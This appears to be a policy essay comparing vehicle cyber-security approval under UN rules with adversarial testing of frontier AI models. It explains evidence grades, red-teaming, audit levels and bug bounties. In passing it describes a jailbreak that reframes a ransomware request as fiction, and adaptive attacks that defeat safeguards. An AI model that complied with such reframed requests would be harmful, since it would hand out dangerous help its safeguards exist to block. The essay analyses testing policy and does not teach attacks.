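# Testing robustness claims under attack: what vehicle approval implies for mandatory red-teaming of frontier AI

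## What it means to test a robustness claim

A robustness claim is a statement that a system keeps working safely, or keeps refusing harmful requests, when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Car makers submit such claims to the authorities that approve vehicles for sale. Developers of the most capable AI models now submit them to regulators too, because the European Union's AI Act requires these developers to test their models adversarially and document the tests. A car maker may claim that its driving system withstands attack, and a model developer may claim that its model's safeguards withstand misuse. Both claims may be true, but it is hard to tell how much of each company's file is evidence that the product resists an attacker and how much is evidence only that the company followed a procedure.

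In 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a system that takes over many driving tasks while the driver remains responsible. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the authority did more than 1,000 test runs itself, on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and checked the data Tesla supplied. The RDW mentions no attempt to trick the car. Cyber security comes under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 155, which *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, calls "audit based". Manufacturers submit their management systems and the agency conducts interviews. The other EU countries may vote on admitting the Tesla system, now renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, as early as 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

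Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The card also reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

### Who approves a vehicle

In type approval, an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle design meets the rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the approval authority of a member state issues the certificates and can refuse or withdraw them. It also designates technical services to carry out checks and tests on its behalf. The United States does not require this approval. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* explains that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles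 and the supervisor checks the vehicles once they are in use.

The RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, or about 200 every working day, so few can get close to the year and a half it spent on the Tesla system. An approval also covers only what the requirements cover, so if no requirement calls for an attack, a vehicle can pass every test without being attacked.

### Adversarial inputs and red-teaming

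An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a machine-learning system err. Suppose someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign. Human drivers still see a stop sign, but a car's camera software classifies it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) surveys a decade of research on such attacks, including attacks on the detection of other vehicles and lanes.

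In the textbook version, the attacker starts from an image *x* and looks for an altered image *x* + *δ* that the software gets wrong, while keeping the size of *δ* within a small limit *ε* so that nobody notices the change. In one early single-step method, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the software's error, then shifts every pixel by *ε* in that direction. This calculation requires access to the model's internals, called white-box access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to either probe it with many queries or prepare the image on a similar model and hope that it also fools the target.

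A language model's input is text. Suppose a user asks for working ransomware and the model refuses. The user then asks for a thriller chapter in which a character types out the program line by line, and the model complies. That would be a jailbreak, and if the same trick worked across many kinds of harmful request, it would be a universal jailbreak. The model's initial refusal is a safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous cyber requests. When they detect one, a less capable model takes over, as Anthropic explained when it released Fable 5 in June 2026.

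In red-teaming, or adversarial testing, people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system fail. This differs in kind from the RDW's test runs in extreme weather, where rain may expose a weakness in a camera, but only by chance.

### Five grades of support

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or secure. Engineers who write one separate the claim from the evidence and from the argument that links the two, as *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* sets out. The evidence for a robustness claim comes in five grades, which the lock on a warehouse door can illustrate. The warehouse's owner has told an insurer that burglars cannot get through the door.

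| Grade of support | What the insurer has | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The owner's word | There may be no lock |
| Documented | The specification, the invoice and written rules on who holds the keys | The lock may still be in its box |
| Shown to be installed | An inspector's note that the right lock is on the door and the bolt moves when the key turns | A thief may be able to open this lock with a hairpin |
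| Tested by the maker | The manufacturer's report that its own staff failed to pick the lock | The staff chose the tools and had reasons to stop early |
| Attacked by an independent party | A report from a locksmith whom the insurer paid to break in | A better burglar with more time may succeed |

If the insurer accepts the owner's claim without the locksmith's report, the claim is unexercised, meaning that no independent party has tried to break what it describes. Paper compliance means meeting a legal duty with documents that show a company followed a process, but not that its product resists attack.

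Most of the confusion is between "installed" and "effective". The warehouse inspector is right that the lock is the specified model, is on the door, and works. All of that remains true if the lock is easy to pick or a burglar can take the door off its hinges. An inspector who checks installation compares the door with a description and is finished once every item has been checked off. To find out whether the lock is effective, someone has to try to get in, and they can never try everything.

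Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the same distinction using sets. Let *G* be the systems that meet all their design goals and *Y* the systems that will avoid a bad outcome. We can observe that a system belongs to *G*, but not that it belongs to *Y*, because that depends on what attackers do in the future. The claim that everything in *G* is also in *Y* fails as soon as an attacker does something the goals' writers had not considered, as the burglar with the screwdriver did.

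European law already recognises the difference for other products. The EU's Cybersecurity Act provides for certificates at three levels of assurance, which the consultancy GRC Solutions compares. "Basic" requires at least a review of the technical documentation, which the company may carry out itself. "Substantial" adds a check for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests that the product correctly implements its security functions. Only "high" adds penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break in, so a product can hold a valid EU security certificate without anyone having attacked it. The "high" level is aimed at attackers with "significant skills and resources", according to *Recital 90* (2025), the compliance firm Prighter's copy of the text.

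The grades rank evidence by kind and are a poor guide to its quality. A manufacturer whose best engineers spend three months testing a lock, using its design drawings, may well learn more than a locksmith who spends an afternoon on it.

### What to ask about a test

The grade alone therefore doesn't determine what a test is worth. That also depends on who attacks; who chooses the attacks; what access, time and freedom to adapt the attackers have; which version they attack; who sees the result; and what happens after a failure.

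A company's own staff know the product best, but they have the least to gain from finding its failures just before launch. The choice of attacks raises a similar problem, because a company that knows the list in advance can prepare for those specific attacks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors of AI developers set their own criteria instead of confirming results on tests the company selected. Experiments with language models support this proposal. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), defences that had looked strong on a fixed list of tests failed against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their method until something works or the budget runs out.

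Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ widely in the access and time auditors get. At the lowest level, auditors typically have a few weeks, query the model from outside, do limited red-teaming and rely heavily on the company's formal statements. At the next level, they have months, see part of the system's internals, and can examine every safeguard and switch it off. The two highest levels would give auditors full access over years and aim to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026 the group judged that neither was feasible yet.

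The result of a robustness test can depend heavily on whether the attacker is free to adapt. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns on the same software. In one round, the defender repaired the code and a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked. The attacker then read the repair and broke in again. A tester who had stopped after repeating the first attack would have passed software that was still vulnerable. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, though these rounds came from continuing sessions and are not separate trials.

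It is easy to overlook which version of a system was tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other. SC Media reported that before Fable 5 launched, the firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed, but that it was attacking the older Claude Opus 4.8 fitted with Fable's safeguards. The result is decent evidence about the safeguards but weaker evidence about the product customers received. Even a test of the right product goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a relaxed filter threshold can materially change how far people can misuse a system.

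The RDW says it cannot always disclose the substance of an approval, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. Such secrecy is often legitimate, but it means people have to trust the authority's reading of evidence they cannot check.

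The consequences of failing a test also differ. An approval authority can refuse the certificate, which prevents the maker from selling the vehicle. If a law requires only that an AI developer run a test and file the report, the developer could comply even if its model failed badly. Someone also has to define failure. In Anthropic's system card, "critical" is the top level of a five-step severity scale that the company drafted with industry partners. A jailbreak scores higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more tasks it works on, the less effort it takes to use and the easier it is to find. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when the flaw became public, would have counted as severe. The same output scores zero today because every scanner finds the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure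 danger, but it means that a developer can truthfully report no critical jailbreak while knowing of several lesser ones.

### What an attack can prove

A successful attack is stronger evidence about a system's security than a failed one. Herley argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, since a system with no known weakness may have one that nobody has found. He gives the example of a password of six lowercase letters that protected an account at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Hardly anyone would call that password strong, and perhaps it lasted only because nobody tried to guess it.

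A failed attack supports a robustness claim only to the extent that the attacker was capable and motivated. If there was no attacker, a clean record barely supports the claim. The RDW reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD Supervised have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. This is useful evidence about ordinary driving, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about tampered road signs unless people were tampering with signs on the roads the cars used.

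A large number of attempts can mislead in the same way. Fable 5 went through a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for breaking a product. SC Media reported about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work, an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Some participants may have been very good, but we can't tell from the count alone, and giving a few experts a month each would have been a different test.

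A successful attack, by contrast, refutes the claim, however many attempts failed before it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) holds that security claims should develop this way, following Karl Popper's philosophy of science, with the claim revised when someone finds a counterexample. What the counterexample refutes depends on how the claim is worded. The bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it did produce two jailbreaks that worked on particular, fairly simple tasks. Those two refute the claim "nobody can jailbreak this model" but not "nobody has found a universal jailbreak". *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model resisted most but not all of the automated attacks that outside researchers ran in June 2026.

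The wording of a robustness claim has to be fixed before the attack begins, because a developer can always narrow the claim afterwards. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, people publicly alleged that a prompt-based jailbreak had succeeded against it. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed that it was a jailbreak.

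## Cyber security approval of vehicles under UN Regulation No. 155

UN Regulation No. 155 governs what a vehicle maker has to show about resistance to hackers before it can sell a new model. In the European Union it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to Britain's VCA. The approval authority or its technical service has to test a vehicle, contrary to the common description that officials only read the maker's file. The test is meant to confirm that the maker has built in the security measures it described. The maker itself has to find out whether those measures would stop an attacker.

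Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the authority first certifies the company and then approves each type of vehicle the company wants to sell.

### Certifying the company

The maker needs a Certificate of Compliance for its cyber security management system, which is its set of processes and responsibilities for handling the risk of attack. These include processes for identifying risks, deciding which ones to reduce, testing vehicles, watching for new attacks and responding to them. They must cover a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type has left the road, which may be decades later. The maker signs a declaration that the processes exist and demonstrates them to the authority. A certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time that the maker still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate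 if it doesn't.

Nobody examines a car at this stage, so an auditor could have good reason to think that the company takes security seriously without knowing whether its next model is easy to break into.

### Approving the vehicle

For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must identify the parts that matter most for security and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". The manufacturer must also protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies. Paragraph 7.3.6 requires it to do "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures implemented", and nobody else has a duty to find out before approval whether the security works.

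The authority or technical service then checks the maker's documents (paragraph 5.1.1). These should show that the maker has gathered information from its suppliers, recorded its risk assessment and test results, designed security measures into the vehicle, and can detect, log and respond to attacks. The authority or technical service also tests a vehicle to verify that the maker "has implemented the cyber security measures they have documented" (paragraph 5.1.2). It can do this alone or with the maker. It tests only a sample of the measures, mainly those addressing risks that the assessment rated as high.

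Suppose that owners can unlock a car by phone, and the manufacturer's file describes a digital signature on every unlock command. The technical service sends the car an unsigned command, and the doors stay locked. This is enough to verify under paragraph 5.1.2 that the car has the documented feature, which is useful because a feature can be in the file but missing from the car. But a thief would use a different attack, such as replaying a recorded genuine command, extracting the signing key, or breaking into the manufacturer's server and having it sign a new command. Annex 5 lists all of these methods, so a careful manufacturer will have tried them. The manufacturer decides how hard to try, though, and the authority learns about the attempts mainly from the manufacturer's report.

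The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules has adopted an interpretation document that suggests what such a report might contain. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022), from Italy's transport ministry, reproduces much of the guidance. The maker can explain what it tested and why, which method it used, how much effort it spent, and what counted as a pass. It can also say whether its own staff, a supplier or an outside company did the testing. The technical service "may" run security tests to confirm the results.

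The guidance is stricter about how the maker reasons than about who carries out the attacks. A maker fails the requirement for a testing process if it assumes its vehicles are secure because no problems have been found, which is the mistake in Herley's password example. It also fails if it takes a vendor's claims at face value. The guidance lists penetration testing as only one of several kinds of test that the maker's process may cover. Another is fuzz testing, in which a program sends a system large amounts of malformed input.

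Some makers pay outside testers to attack their vehicles. HORIBA MIRA's *FCEV Bus Penetration Test for R155 Compliance* (2025) describes one such test on a Wrightbus hydrogen fuel-cell bus. The testers worked "grey-box", with partial knowledge of the bus's systems, which saved them some reverse-engineering time. They agreed a test plan and then probed a range of connected interfaces, communication networks and diagnostic ports while the approval authority watched. This is much better evidence than a report by the maker's own staff. However, the maker still chose and paid the testers, and agreeing a plan beforehand may have limited how freely they could follow up unexpected findings. Since the regulation contains no mention of penetration testing, another maker could apply with in-house tests alone, and the authority would have to decide whether they were sufficient.

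### What follows from failure

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment is not exhaustive, or if the manufacturer has not protected the vehicle against the risks it identified, tested its measures sufficiently, or secured any built-in environment for aftermarket software. It must also refuse if the manufacturer provides too little information for it to judge.

A successful attack by the authority's own testers is not on this list. An authority whose testers broke into a car could still refuse approval, but it would have to argue that the break-in proved the maker had breached one of its duties. This might be hard, because the regulation requires only "proportionate" mitigations, and under the UN guidance the remaining risk should fall within the maker's own stated tolerance. If the testers had needed ten hours and taken the dashboard apart, the maker could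 reply that it had considered such an attack, rated it unlikely and accepted the risk. The authority might well disagree, but the regulation contains no threshold that would settle the argument.

The maker's duties continue after approval. At least once a year, it must report the results of its monitoring, including any new attacks, and confirm that its security measures still work. The authority must verify this information and can order the maker to fix any measure that has stopped working. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the maker's certificate, and the vehicle approvals that depend on it may be withdrawn too. The maker must also notify the authority of changes to a vehicle that affect its security, and the authority decides whether to reassess the vehicle.

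These duties help keep the approval up to date, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to attack the vehicle again. The yearly confirmation comes from the vehicle's manufacturer, and the regulation gives the authority no method for verifying it.

Authorities must notify each other when they refuse or withdraw an approval. The regulation does not require them to tell the public, so a buyer may never learn that a vehicle model failed at the first attempt.

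### Two days of repeated tests in Italy

Paragraph 5.1.2 does not specify how many measures the authority should sample, how long it should spend or who should do the testing. Each authority writes its own procedure. Italy's Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili set out its procedure in unusual detail in July 2022. Under it, approving a vehicle takes at most 17 days of work, including three for reviewing documents, three for an assessment at the maker's site and two for repeating tests on the vehicle.

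The technical service, which in Italy is part of the ministry, studies the maker's risk analysis and the results of tests that the maker or an accredited laboratory has done. It then chooses some of those tests to repeat under its own supervision. The guidelines describe this as a check on the "effectiveness" of the maker's security measures, which is more than paragraph 5.1.2 requires.

Repeating tests is a poor way to achieve that aim. A car that has passed a test will probably pass it again. The second run can usefully expose an invented result, a badly conducted test, or a car that differs from the one the maker tested, but it will find a new weakness only by luck. This is why repeating the first attack was not enough in the experiment with attacking and defending AI agents.

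The team consists of a manager, a cyber security expert and a specialist in type approval, though two people can fill all three roles. The cyber security expert needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture, a professional licence, five years in a technical service, thorough knowledge of the regulation and of security standards, and at least 40 hours of training on the regulation and on ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's standard for vehicle cyber security. None of these requirements includes experience of breaking into systems. The outside experts whom the technical service normally brings in to help with the tests may well have that experience, but the minimum qualifications apply only to the service's own team.

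The assessors then score the vehicle on eight items, which correspond to the eight requirements in paragraph 7.3 of the regulation. A score of 2 means that something "exists and is operational". A score of 1 means that it is incomplete, undocumented or only occasionally in operation, and 0 means that it doesn't exist or doesn't operate. If *s*₁ to *s*₈ are the scores, the average is

*M* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₈) / 8.

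The vehicle passes if *M* is at least 1.7, no score is 0, and the repeated tests give satisfactory results. In practice it needs at least 14 of the 16 possible points.

| Scores on the eight items | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six 2s and two 1s | 1.75 | Pass, if the repeated tests also succeed |
| Five 2s and three 1s | 1.625 | Fail |
| Seven 2s and one 0 | 1.75 | Fail, because of the zero |

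One of the eight items covers the maker's own testing of whether its security works. A vehicle can score 1 on this item and still pass, because full marks on other items make up for it. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which makes insufficient testing a ground for refusal regardless of the maker's other work. An assessor who gives a 1 and approves the vehicle must consider the testing incomplete but sufficient.

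The top score, "exists and is operational", indicates that a measure is installed, but not necessarily that it is effective.

Italy uses a similar scale to audit the company's management system, with 14 items. An average of 1.7 is a pass, and an average between 1.4 and 1.7 is a pass with reservations, so the company must make corrections and face another audit. The company gets one extra point if somebody outside it carried out the tests. A company with nine 2s and five 1s has 23 points, an average of 1.64, and passes with reservations. The extra point would raise its average to 1.71, a full pass. The ministry is right to value outside testing, but a bonus point is an odd way to do so. It can cancel out a shortcoming in something unrelated, such as monitoring, and a company with high marks elsewhere can pass without it.

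### Altered road signs and Annex 5

Most of the threats in Annex 5 involve someone getting into a computer or a communication channel. The list includes malware on a USB stick, false messages on the car's internal network, tampered software updates and dishonest staff with access to the maker's servers. A few entries concern what the vehicle senses, but none mentions altered signs or objects designed to deceive a camera, such as the stop sign with stickers. The mitigations listed for the closest entries would do little against such a sign.

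| Threat in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation | Use against an altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| False messages, including satellite-navigation signals (4.1) | The vehicle verifies that messages are authentic and unaltered | None, because a painted sign carries no signature to verify |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors (16.3) | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker doesn't connect to the car |
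| Manipulation of what a sensor collects, such as a magnet held against a gearbox sensor (32.1) | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because the attacker never touches the car |
| Falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed (20.4) | Access controls, and possibly a comparison of data from different sources | A comparison might help |

The magnet example is the most similar to the stickers on the sign. The gearbox sensor detects a magnetic field, so a magnet next to it produces a false reading without any hacking. But the magnet corrupts the sensor's reading, whereas the camera records the altered sign accurately and the error occurs when the software classifies the image. Securing the camera and encrypting its output would not prevent this error, because the software would still receive the misleading image.

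Comparing sources is the most promising of the listed measures. If the car's map shows a stop sign at a junction but the camera detects a speed limit sign, the car can slow down. This works less well at roadworks, where the sign may be newer than the map, and a car that always relied on its map would ignore genuine temporary signs. Annex 5 states only that attacks on sensor data "could" be mitigated this way, in the part about falsified records.

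Even sensor attacks on the list have caused uncertainty. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that in 2022 SAE International, an engineering association, asked the UN working party to clarify what Annex 5 requires on authenticating satellite-navigation messages. Associations of car makers and parts suppliers commented on its proposals.

A maker cannot ignore a threat just because Annex 5 omits it, since the risk assessment has to cover "any other relevant risk". Yan and Yin's survey shows that researchers have been publishing attacks on cameras for a decade, so a conscientious maker would include them. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a less conscientious maker could argue that a sticker on a road sign does not threaten either kind of component. The opposite reading seems to me to fit the regulation's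 purpose better, since the attack is designed to make the car's electronics go wrong, but the text does not settle the question.

If the maker leaves altered signs out of its risk assessment, it documents no measure against them, so the technical service has none to verify under paragraph 5.1.2 and an Italian assessor has no earlier test to repeat. The authority could still object that the risk assessment was not exhaustive, but only if an official thought of the attack. Otherwise the car can be approved with every document in order, while any claim that it copes with altered signs remains untested. Separate UN rules cover automated driving itself.

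### Differences between authorities

An approval from one country counts in many others. Dutch approvals, for example, apply in all 27 EU countries and 37 countries worldwide (Butcher, 2022). But each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels. It must describe them to the other authorities at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. The others can comment, and if the authorities cannot resolve a dispute, a UN working party must agree on a common interpretation.

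This gives makers a reason to prefer a lenient authority, if there is one. Italy's application form partly guards against this by requiring the maker to declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same vehicle type. The declaration doesn't help if the maker went to the lenient authority first.

The regulation's drafters expected authorities to differ. Before its adoption, they held a trial phase to make the requirements clearer and the outcomes more comparable, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Test Phase Coordination (TFCS-TPCM)*. Authorities have continued to compare their practice in workshops since then, but a disagreement has persisted over whether an authority should approve a vehicle when a different authority has certified the company. This was the main outstanding issue in September 2022, according to the meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. The UN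 forum amended its guidance in 2023 after further workshops.

Germany later reported a case in which the split between two authorities had made it harder to assess the vehicle and enforce the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In April 2026 Germany proposed that both documents should come from the same authority. Britain warned of "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities, but by May it had joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in sponsoring such a rule (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026). In June the associations of car makers and suppliers proposed that makers should provide additional information, and the working group was still reviewing the proposals in September (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The dispute matters because the authority that approves the car relies on another authority's judgement of the company, and the maker's yearly reports may go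 to only one of them.

China is outside the approval system but was drafting a national standard based on the regulation. In May 2022 its representative told the UN working party that the lack of pass/fail criteria was making this difficult, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2022).

China eventually issued GB 44495-2024, *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), which has been mandatory since January 2026. The standard prescribes test methods, with about twelve pages on inspection and testing and about five on the technical requirements. It also requires a management system, so China has added prescribed tests to the approval of processes.

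Prescribed test methods make it easier for two laboratories to reach the same verdict on the same car, and for an outsider to know what that verdict means. But because the methods are published, the manufacturer can prepare for each listed attack.

### The case for approving processes

The main argument for the UN's approach is that threats change faster than officials can rewrite a list of tests. A crash test from ten years ago is still informative because the physics of hitting a wall has not changed, but a list of hacks that old would mostly test whether the car resists attacks the industry has long known how to stop. If the authority instead makes sure that the company looks for new threats and responds to them, the approval should keep some of its value as attackers improve.

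The pace of rule-making supports this argument. China was already drafting its standard in May 2022, and the standard took effect more than three and a half years later. UN negotiators have spent four years on which authority should sign a certificate, a question that involves no new technology. They seem very unlikely to be able to keep a list of attacks up to date. A fixed test also tempts makers to build for the test, as the diesel emissions scandal showed.

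Process duties also cover flaws discovered after sale, which a test before sale cannot. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in the phone-unlocking system when the car is six years old. Regulation No. 155 requires the maker to have a process for learning of the flaw and dealing with it within a reasonable time, even if the maker stopped building the car years ago. If approval consisted only of a test, it would impose no further duty on the maker once the car had passed.

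These reasons justify regulating processes, but they do little to justify leaving out an independent attack. Fast-changing threats make a fixed list of attacks go out of date. A rule that requires skilled outsiders to try to break in avoids this problem, because it can specify their skill, access and time and leave the methods to them. The "high" level of the EU's Cybersecurity Act shows that regulators know how to require an attack.

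The argument for auditing processes also assumes that companies with good processes make vehicles that are hard to break into, which the approval never checks. The assumption is plausible, because a company that looks for flaws will usually find more of them than one that doesn't. But nobody independent has to attack the vehicles, so the system produces little evidence of how strong the connection is. Authorities could test it by attacking a random sample of approved vehicles every year and comparing the results with the companies' audit scores. If vehicles from highly rated companies were no harder to break into than the rest, the audit scores would be a poor measure of vehicle security.

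Monitoring, which is meant to keep the approval current, can also miss some attacks. It works best on attacks that leave traces, such as a flood of strange messages or a failed attempt to install software. A car that misreads an altered stop sign may record only that it detected a speed limit sign and drove on. This would look like ordinary driving to the maker's analysts, perhaps even after a crash. A maker is unlikely to learn much about such attacks by waiting for reports from the road, so someone has to test for them, for example by putting stickers on a sign and driving a car past it.

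Authorities seem able to demand more without an amendment to the regulation. Paragraph 5.1.2 lets them test a vehicle themselves and look beyond the risks the maker rated as high. They also set their own criteria for what counts as "appropriate and sufficient" testing under paragraph 7.3.6. An authority could announce that it will accept only tests that include outsiders attacking the vehicle with the authority's staff present, as happened with the Wrightbus bus. Other authorities would have 14 days to comment, and makers that disliked the condition could apply in another country.

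## Approval of automated driving and attacks on its sensors

Vehicle authorities test how well automated cars drive, and a car can fail these tests. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. While active, the system drives in place of the driver.

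The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the car can reliably recognise a target. A car that can drive itself at up to 60 km/h needs a range of at least 46 metres, and one that can do so at up to 130 km/h needs at least 150 metres. The technical service then checks on a test track that the car detects a road user at the declared distance or further.

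The minimum ranges assume that the car brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed of *v* m/s then takes *v*²/10 metres, or about 130 metres at 130 km/h. That leaves 20 of the 150 metres, or just over half a second, for the car to notice the obstacle and start braking. If the car's real range were 120 metres, the track test should reveal it.

Under the original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the authority also feeds false signals into at least one unit of the system to simulate an internal failure, and checks how the car reacts. It does not check what happens when several units fail at once. This is reasonable for accidents, because two unrelated parts seldom fail at the same time, but an attacker can cause two failures together.

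### What Regulation No. 157 requires against attackers

Paragraph 9.1 states that the system's effectiveness "shall not be adversely affected by cyber-attacks, cyber threats and vulnerabilities". This requirement is broad, and a car that obeyed an altered speed limit sign might well breach it. But under the next sentence, the maker proves that its security measures are effective by complying with Regulation No. 155. The technical service tests the maker's claimed detection range on the track, while the maker supports its claim about attacks with an approval under Regulation No. 155, which requires nobody except the maker to check whether the security works.

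Two other provisions come closer to covering the altered sign. Paragraph 7.1.8 deals with a "perception malfunction without failure", in which the car misperceives something although no part has broken. A single such malfunction "should not" cause a hazardous event, and the maker has to satisfy the technical service that its design prevents this. A misread sign seems to be this kind of malfunction, but the paragraph covers only a single one, and an altered sign may cause misreadings in one frame after another, and then in the next car.

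The second provision is in Annex 4, which sets out how the authority examines the maker's safety analysis. In the 2021 text, the authority must confirm that the analysis covers, where applicable, "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", intentional tampering and cyberattacks that affect safety. An official who thinks of altered signs could raise them under any of these headings. But tampering appears in the same item as misuse and mistakes by the driver, which suggests it means a driver tricking the car's attention monitor rather than a stranger altering signs. For cyberattacks, the maker can rely on its analysis for Regulation No. 155. The authority then spot-checks selected hazards or cyber threats to see whether the maker's argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the maker has acted on it.

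Regulation No. 157 therefore does slightly more than refer to Regulation No. 155, because it gives a sceptical official grounds to ask about deception.

### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

The EU has its own rules for vehicles that can drive with nobody at the wheel, such as shuttles within a fixed area, lorries on a fixed route and cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires these vehicles to detect traffic signs and respond to them appropriately. It also requires "operational safety", which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses of the system itself, such as a missed detection; from disturbances such as fog, shadows or infrastructure; and from reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by occupants and other road users.

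Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign at night and a shuttle drives through the junction the next morning without stopping. The shuttle has made a false detection, which fits the first part of the definition. Whether this is also "misuse" by a "road user" is doubtful, since the person who placed the stickers may not be using the road when the shuttle passes. An authority could reasonably insist that the maker deal with such signs, but the maker could reply that the definition concerns ordinary traffic and that deliberate attacks belong under cyber security.

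The definition of "unreasonable risk" helps the maker, because a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. If a fleet of shuttles has 80 crashes in a period in which human drivers would have had 100, and tampered signs cause one more, the fleet is still safer than human drivers. The maker could truthfully declare that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk even if every tampered sign fooled it. The rules for driverless vehicles mostly concern overall safety rather than robustness.

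The cyber security clause is narrower than the one in Regulation No. 157. It requires the driving system to be "protected from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation No 155". Altering a road sign does not involve gaining access to the system. The cyber security entries on the application form are for two numbers, the vehicle's cyber security approval number and the number of the manufacturer's management-system certificate.

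In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended these rules but left the clause on unauthorised access unchanged. It shows how specific a regulator can be about driving tests. For cars that park themselves, testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios, but the manufacturer specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object" the car must detect.

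Nobody disguises the object in these collision tests. However, some parking systems use markers in the car park to locate themselves, and the amendment requires the maker to ensure the "security" of information from outside the vehicle. An authority could read this to cover a marker that somebody has moved or copied, and ask for a test of whether the system is deceived.

Any extra scenario has to belong to the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the maker designed it. The regulation also requires the system to recognise when it has left those conditions, and a car that treats a forged marker as real has failed to do so. A maker would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that it never designed the car for forged markers.

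### UN Regulation No. 185

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect as Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

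The new regulation puts less weight on tests than its predecessor. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that it relies more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The maker uses the safety case to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The evidence comes from simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and regulators audit whether the maker's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions".

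Inside Global Tech's summary lists cyber security and protection against foreseeable misuse as separate requirements. Its example of protection against misuse is that the car disables its manual controls while driving itself, so that a passenger can't grab the wheel. The summary doesn't mention attacks in which someone outside the car deceives its sensors, and these don't clearly fall under either requirement.

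A safety case could nevertheless handle altered signs better than a fixed list of tests could. The maker might claim that its car stops at a junction even when someone has tampered with the sign, argue that the car checks its map as well as its camera, and support this with track tests using altered signs. An assessor could then challenge each step. If the maker leaves out altered signs, though, the audit depends on the assessor thinking of them, as under Regulation No. 155.

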